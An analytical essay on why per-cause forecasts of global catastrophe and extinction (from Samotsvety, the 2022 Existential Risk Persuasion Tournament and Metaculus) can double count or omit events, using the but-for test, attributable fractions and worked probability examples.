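The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) deliberately counts a catastrophe with more than one cause under each cause. Its forecasters estimated the chance that each of 16 dangers would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. If AI invents a biological weapon and an army uses it in a third world war, they count the event under AI, biological weapons and the world war.

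The 16 figures add up to about 98 percent, which overstates the chance of at least one such disaster. The 23 percent for war already includes the 12 percent for a third world war and the 0.92 percent for an American civil war. If those two entries are removed and the others are treated as independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 61 percent. It is lower if disasters involving AI, war and biological weapons tend to occur together.

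Even with an explicit rule, the forecasters weren't sure what to count. One forecaster included AI-powered wars when estimating the risk from AI. The estimate combined a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70 percent chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40 percent. But a forecaster commenting on war was unsure whether AI-caused wars belonged under AI. The forecasters' answers for AI ranged from 1 to 40 percent, perhaps partly because they had different ideas about what the category includes.

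### The but-for test

Courts often decide whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened *but for* what that person did. The organizers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament borrowed this test. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters in the tournament argued about threats to humanity for four months without changing each other's views much.

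The tournament's nuclear question concerned incidents that would kill more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Deaths from a nuclear winter counted as well as deaths from the explosions. Nuclear weapons counted as a cause of an event if it "would not have occurred or would have counterfactually been extremely unlikely to occur" without their substantial involvement in the year before. The organizers also suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work. If the event would still have been almost as likely, the weapons didn't count as a cause. A panel of experts would settle disputed cases.

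In the virus example, the group couldn't have designed the virus without AI, and nobody would have died without the virus. Both causes pass the test, so the extinction counts under both. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, Metaculus uses almost the same wording in a question about AI reducing the human population below 5,000. A forecaster who answered that question and a similar one about pathogens would be right to include this future in both answers, but adding the answers together would count it twice.

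When either of two causes would have been enough to produce a catastrophe, the but-for test leaves the catastrophe out. Suppose a lethal virus has already infected everyone when a nuclear war breaks out, and either one alone would have left no survivors. Everyone would still have died if only one of them had happened, so neither is a but-for cause of human extinction. Someone who added up the risks cause by cause would therefore miss this extinction.

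Lawyers and philosophers have long known about this problem, usually from the example of two people who each start a fire big enough to burn down the same house. One response is to describe the event more precisely. Humanity would have gone extinct without the war, but not in that week and not from the blasts and the cold, so the war was necessary for the extinction described that way. However, almost anything becomes necessary if the description is precise enough, including the weather that day.

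Another response is to apply the test to both causes together. With neither the war nor the virus, humanity would have survived, so the pair passes. This gives the right answer for "war or disease," but it still doesn't give a separate figure for either.

How finely a list divides its causes can therefore change the sum. Suppose two rival companies' AI systems are each about to kill everyone, and one does so first. That system isn't a but-for cause, because if it alone had been stopped, the other would have killed everyone anyway. But AI as a whole is a but-for cause, because without any AI systems people would have survived. A list of but-for causes with one entry for AI would count this extinction once, while a list with a separate entry for each company's systems wouldn't count it at all.

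The test also leaves out help that was important but not essential. Suppose the group would have had a 30 percent chance of designing the virus without AI. That isn't "extremely unlikely," so the extinction would count only under biology, even though AI greatly improved the group's chances. Because of the one-year limit, the extinction would also count only under biology if an AI system designed the virus in 2040 and the group released it three years later without further help from AI.

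| History | Causes that pass the test | Times counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have designed the virus without AI | AI and the virus | 2 |
| The group had a 30 percent chance of designing it without AI | The virus | 1 |
| A virus and a nuclear war would each have killed everyone | None | 0 |

Double counting and omissions can cancel out. Suppose that 10 of 100 equally likely futures end in extinction. Four of these extinctions have one but-for cause, three have two, and three have none. The figures for the causes add up to 4 + 6 + 0 = 10 percent, which is the correct total, even though three extinctions are counted twice and three are not counted at all. A list of causes can therefore add up to the right total even if the causes are not mutually exclusive.

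### Removing one of two risks

Ord has an example with two independent existential risks, one of 10 percent and one of 90 percent. In 100 equally likely futures, they would be distributed like this:

| Which risks would destroy humanity's potential | Futures |
|---|---|
| Only the smaller | 1 |
| Only the larger | 81 |
| Either one | 9 |
| Neither | 9 |

The total risk is 1 + 81 + 9 = 91 percent. In the 9 percent of futures where either would be enough on its own, whichever comes first causes the catastrophe, and the other would have caused it later.

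Removing the smaller risk lowers the total from 91 to 90 percent. It saves only 1 future, because the larger risk still ruins the other 9. Removing the larger risk lowers the total from 91 to 10 percent and saves 81 futures. The larger risk is 9 times as likely as the smaller one, but removing it does 81 times as much good. For two independent risks, the rule is:

reduction from removing A = P(A) × [1 − P(B)]

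The reductions add up to 82 percentage points, but removing both risks would lower the total by 91. The other 9 points are futures that can be saved only by removing both risks. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by 1 point if the larger risk remains, but by 10 points if the larger risk is already gone, so work on a small risk can look almost useless in a very dangerous world and become much more valuable as the world gets safer.

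The effect is slight when both risks are small. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13.0 percent. Removing the AI risk would lower that chance by 9.7 percentage points, and removing the pandemic risk instead would lower it by 3.0, for a total of 12.7.

### Shares of preventable risk

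The preventable share of a cause is the part of the total risk that would disappear if the cause were removed. In Ord's example, the smaller risk has a share of 1/91, or about 1 percent, and the larger has a share of 81/91, or about 89 percent. The two shares add up to about 90 percent. But in a world where the only danger was a virus that terrorists could design only with AI, AI and biology would each have a share of 100 percent, because removing either would remove all the risk.

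Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with the *attributable fraction*, the share of cases of a disease that wouldn't have occurred without some cause. Babies born with the genetic disorder phenylketonuria can't properly break down a substance found in most protein-rich foods. They usually develop severe intellectual disabilities on an ordinary diet, but most don't if they start a special diet early. The disabilities require both the disorder and an ordinary diet, so the attributable fraction is 100 percent for each, and adding the two would count every case twice.

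The shares can also add up to more than 100 percent when neither cause is necessary. Suppose lung cancer kills 1 in 1,000 workers who neither smoke nor handle asbestos, 5 in 1,000 who only handle asbestos, 10 in 1,000 who only smoke, and 50 in 1,000 who do both. (The numbers are invented, but smoking and asbestos do make each other more dangerous.) Among workers who do both, avoiding cigarettes would have prevented 45 of the 50 deaths, or 90 percent. Avoiding asbestos would have prevented 40, or 80 percent, so the shares add up to 170 percent.

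These figures can help a factory owner decide what to do first, but they would be misleading in a pie chart, where people expect the slices to add up to the whole.

Official death statistics use a different rule, which puts each death in exactly one category, so the categories add up to the total. Under the World Health Organization's system, a doctor lists the conditions that led to a death, and statisticians assign the death to one *underlying cause*, roughly the disease or injury that started the chain. If an old man falls, breaks his hip and dies of pneumonia, statisticians record a death from a fall.

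Classifying each death only by its underlying cause makes some opportunities for prevention harder to see. If someone with HIV dies of tuberculosis, the underlying cause is recorded as HIV. A health minister who looked only at underlying causes would underestimate how many lives better tuberculosis treatment could save.

An analyst could apply this rule to existential catastrophes, but would first have to decide where the chain of causes begins. The group decided to kill everyone, an AI system designed the virus, and the virus started the infections. The extinction could be classified under terrorism, AI or biology, depending on which of these events counts as the start. Any of these choices puts each catastrophe in exactly one category if the analyst applies it consistently.

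Another option is to divide the credit between the risks by averaging. In Ord's example, removing the smaller risk lowers the total by 1 point if removed first and by 10 if removed second, an average of 5.5. Removing the larger risk lowers it by 81 points if removed first and by 90 if removed second, an average of 85.5. The averages add up to 91, the whole risk. Epidemiologists sometimes use averages like these when they want shares that total 100 percent. But no single policy would lower the total by 5.5 points, so someone choosing a policy needs the 1-point or 10-point figure instead.

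### The tournament's totals

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, published a summary with Rose Hadshar that gives the superforecasters' median probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from each cause by 2100. A "catastrophe" kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
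|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, asked directly | 9.05% | 1% |

These figures give no evidence that double counting inflated the sums, even though the but-for test lets one catastrophe count under two causes. Inflated sums should be higher than the direct answers, but the sum is about 12 percent lower for catastrophe and less than half the direct answer for extinction.

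They aren't good evidence against overlap either, because medians can hide it. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| | War | Disease | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 6% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| Third forecaster | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Mean | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

The medians for war and disease add up to 2 percent, far below the median total of 6 percent, even though the first two forecasters both think the dangers overlap. The overlap does appear in the means, since 2.7 and 2.7 percent add up to more than the mean total of 4.7 percent. It doesn't appear in the medians because the forecasters disagree about which danger is the serious one. Only one person gives each danger a high estimate, and that estimate doesn't raise the median.

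Adding the median forecasts for each cause would be more reliable if the people most worried about one danger were also the most worried about all the others. If every forecaster had the same rank on every question, the sum of the medians would equal the median of the forecasters' individual totals.

The list of causes is also incomplete. The superforecasters' direct answer could include climate change, a technology not yet invented, or anything else that might kill a tenth of humanity. These other causes could explain the gap of about one percentage point for catastrophe, even if the use of medians contributed nothing to it.

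The gap for extinction is proportionally much larger, and people's preference for round percentages may explain part of it. With probabilities this small, rounding an estimate up to 1 percent could easily double a total.

The estimates also came from different groups of people. The organizers left pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders feared spreading dangerous information, and asked about them in a later survey that most participants answered. The 78 superforecasters who answered that survey had given a median 0.225 percent chance of extinction from AI, compared with 0.38 percent for all the superforecasters who answered the AI question. Using the lower figure would reduce the sum for extinction from 0.47 to about 0.32 percent. The choice of respondents can therefore affect the sum more than any plausible overlap between AI and engineered pathogens, because the median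 for engineered pathogens was only 0.01 percent.

The figures for AI are also old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the tournament's first results, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given 24.6 percent. This is a reason to treat the superforecasters' low figure for AI risk with caution, but not to adopt the specialists' figure of 3 percent for extinction, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to how worried people were about the long term.

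In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about disasters of the same size. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median forecasts were a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent, which avoids dividing one median by another. The median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress.

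The shares of risk assigned to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent, because a catastrophe with two causes counts toward both. Suppose that 15 of 100 futures contain a catastrophe and that AI plays an essential part in 10 of those 15, a share of 67 percent. In 5 of those 10, the AI works through nuclear weapons or pathogens, which are also involved in the 5 catastrophes without AI. Nuclear weapons and pathogens together therefore also have a share of 10 in 15, and the two shares add up to 133 percent.

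The experts disagreed about how common such mixed cases would be. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. But even if the first group is right, nuclear weapons and pathogens are no less dangerous. If AI had an essential role in every future pandemic, AI and pathogens would each have a 100 percent share of pandemic risk.

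### Why the Metaculus forecasts exceed 100 percent

In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, by contrast, the forecasts for different causes added up to 150 percent, according to one commenter. Forecasters assume that a global catastrophe happens, and then estimate separately how likely it is to be due to AI, nuclear war and each of several other causes. The commenter suspected that AI overlapped with both nuclear war and biotechnology.

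The rules define a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10 percent in the human population in five years or less. *Probability of AI caused disaster* quotes part of the AI question, which covers a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)." "Principally" suggests that each catastrophe should have one main cause, as in death statistics, which would leave much less room for overlap than the but-for test does. But each question has its own answer, so users don't have to choose a single cause across the series. In the virus example, one person could reasonably attribute the deaths principally to the use of AI, and another to biotechnology.

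A user called Tamay (2021), in *Ragnarök Question Series*, added a question about "other risks," meant for whatever the rest of the series leaves out. With it, the most recent figures are:

| Cause, if a catastrophe happens | Forecast | Number of forecasters | Source and date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 468 | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 222 | Metaculus, 2025 |
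| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 | Metaculus, 2025 |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 33 | Tamay, 2025 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 279 | Metaculus, 2025 |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 77 | Tamay, 2025 |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | Not given | Metaculus, 2025 |
| Sum | 112.1% | | |

The excess is now much smaller than the commenter found. The sum mixes dates, because most of the figures are older than the one for AI. *Probability of AI caused disaster* reports an earlier AI forecast of 40 percent, and using it in place of 25 percent would raise the sum to about 127 percent.

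Using medians doesn't explain the excess, because the means are higher. In older versions of three of the questions, the median and mean were 35 and 40.2 percent for Tamay's AI question, 26 and 30.3 percent for the nuclear war question on Metaculus, and 27 and 29.4 percent for Tamay's biotechnology question. The medians add up to 88 percent, but the means add up to 99.9 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the other four causes.

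Mean forecasts are sure to total 100 percent only when the same people divide 100 percent among all the causes, but Metaculus users choose which questions to answer. Suppose half of the users give AI 60 percent and biotechnology 10 percent, and the other half give AI 10 percent and biotechnology 60 percent. If each half answers only the question about the danger it considers more serious, both forecasts will be 60 percent and will total 120 percent, even though nobody has been inconsistent or put one catastrophe under two headings.

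Only 33 people answered the question about other risks, compared with 468 for AI, yet it adds 20.6 percentage points to the sum, which would be 91.5 percent without it. Someone who answered only that question may also have understood "other risks" differently from the people who answered the questions about named causes.

Answers on forecasting websites can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to overlap. *Probability of AI caused disaster* gives an example from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions. Users gave a 55 percent chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029, and a 56 percent chance that one would kill at least 10,000. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000, so the second probability can't be higher. Few people had bet on either question, and the error is only one point, but small errors like this can add up in a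 sum across seven questions.

The remaining explanation is that more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100. A nuclear war in 2040 and an engineered pandemic in 2070 would make both causes correct answers, even if each disaster had only one cause. The question titles don't limit the questions to the first catastrophe.

The effect could be large enough to explain the current excess. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks about a catastrophe from any cause, and the forecast in 2025 was 35 percent. If catastrophes strike independently and at a constant rate, a 35 percent chance of at least one means an average of −ln(1 − 0.35), or about 0.43, catastrophes per future, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by 0.35 gives an average of about 1.23 catastrophes in futures that have at least one.

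If each catastrophe had exactly one cause, the seven forecasts could therefore add up to nearly 123 percent. Two catastrophes with the same cause would count only once, and adjusting for this in proportion to the forecasts lowers the maximum to about 118 percent. The actual sum, 112 percent, is below that limit, so it doesn't require any catastrophe to have two causes.

This calculation can't explain a total of 150 percent. When *Probability of AI caused disaster* recorded the forecasts, the chance of any catastrophe was 33 percent, which gives an average of about 1.21 catastrophes per future with at least one, or a total of about 121 percent. To reach 150 percent, catastrophes would have to cluster much more strongly than the calculation assumes, perhaps because one disaster leaves people less able to prevent the next. If they don't, overlapping causes or differences among the forecasts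 must account for at least 29 of the 50 extra points.

The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, Metaculus could ask one group of people about the first catastrophe only, with separate options for AI alone, biotechnology alone and both together. If most of the excess disappeared and people gave "both together" a high probability, overlap would be the main explanation. If they gave it a low probability, the excess would have come mainly from later catastrophes or from different people answering different questions.
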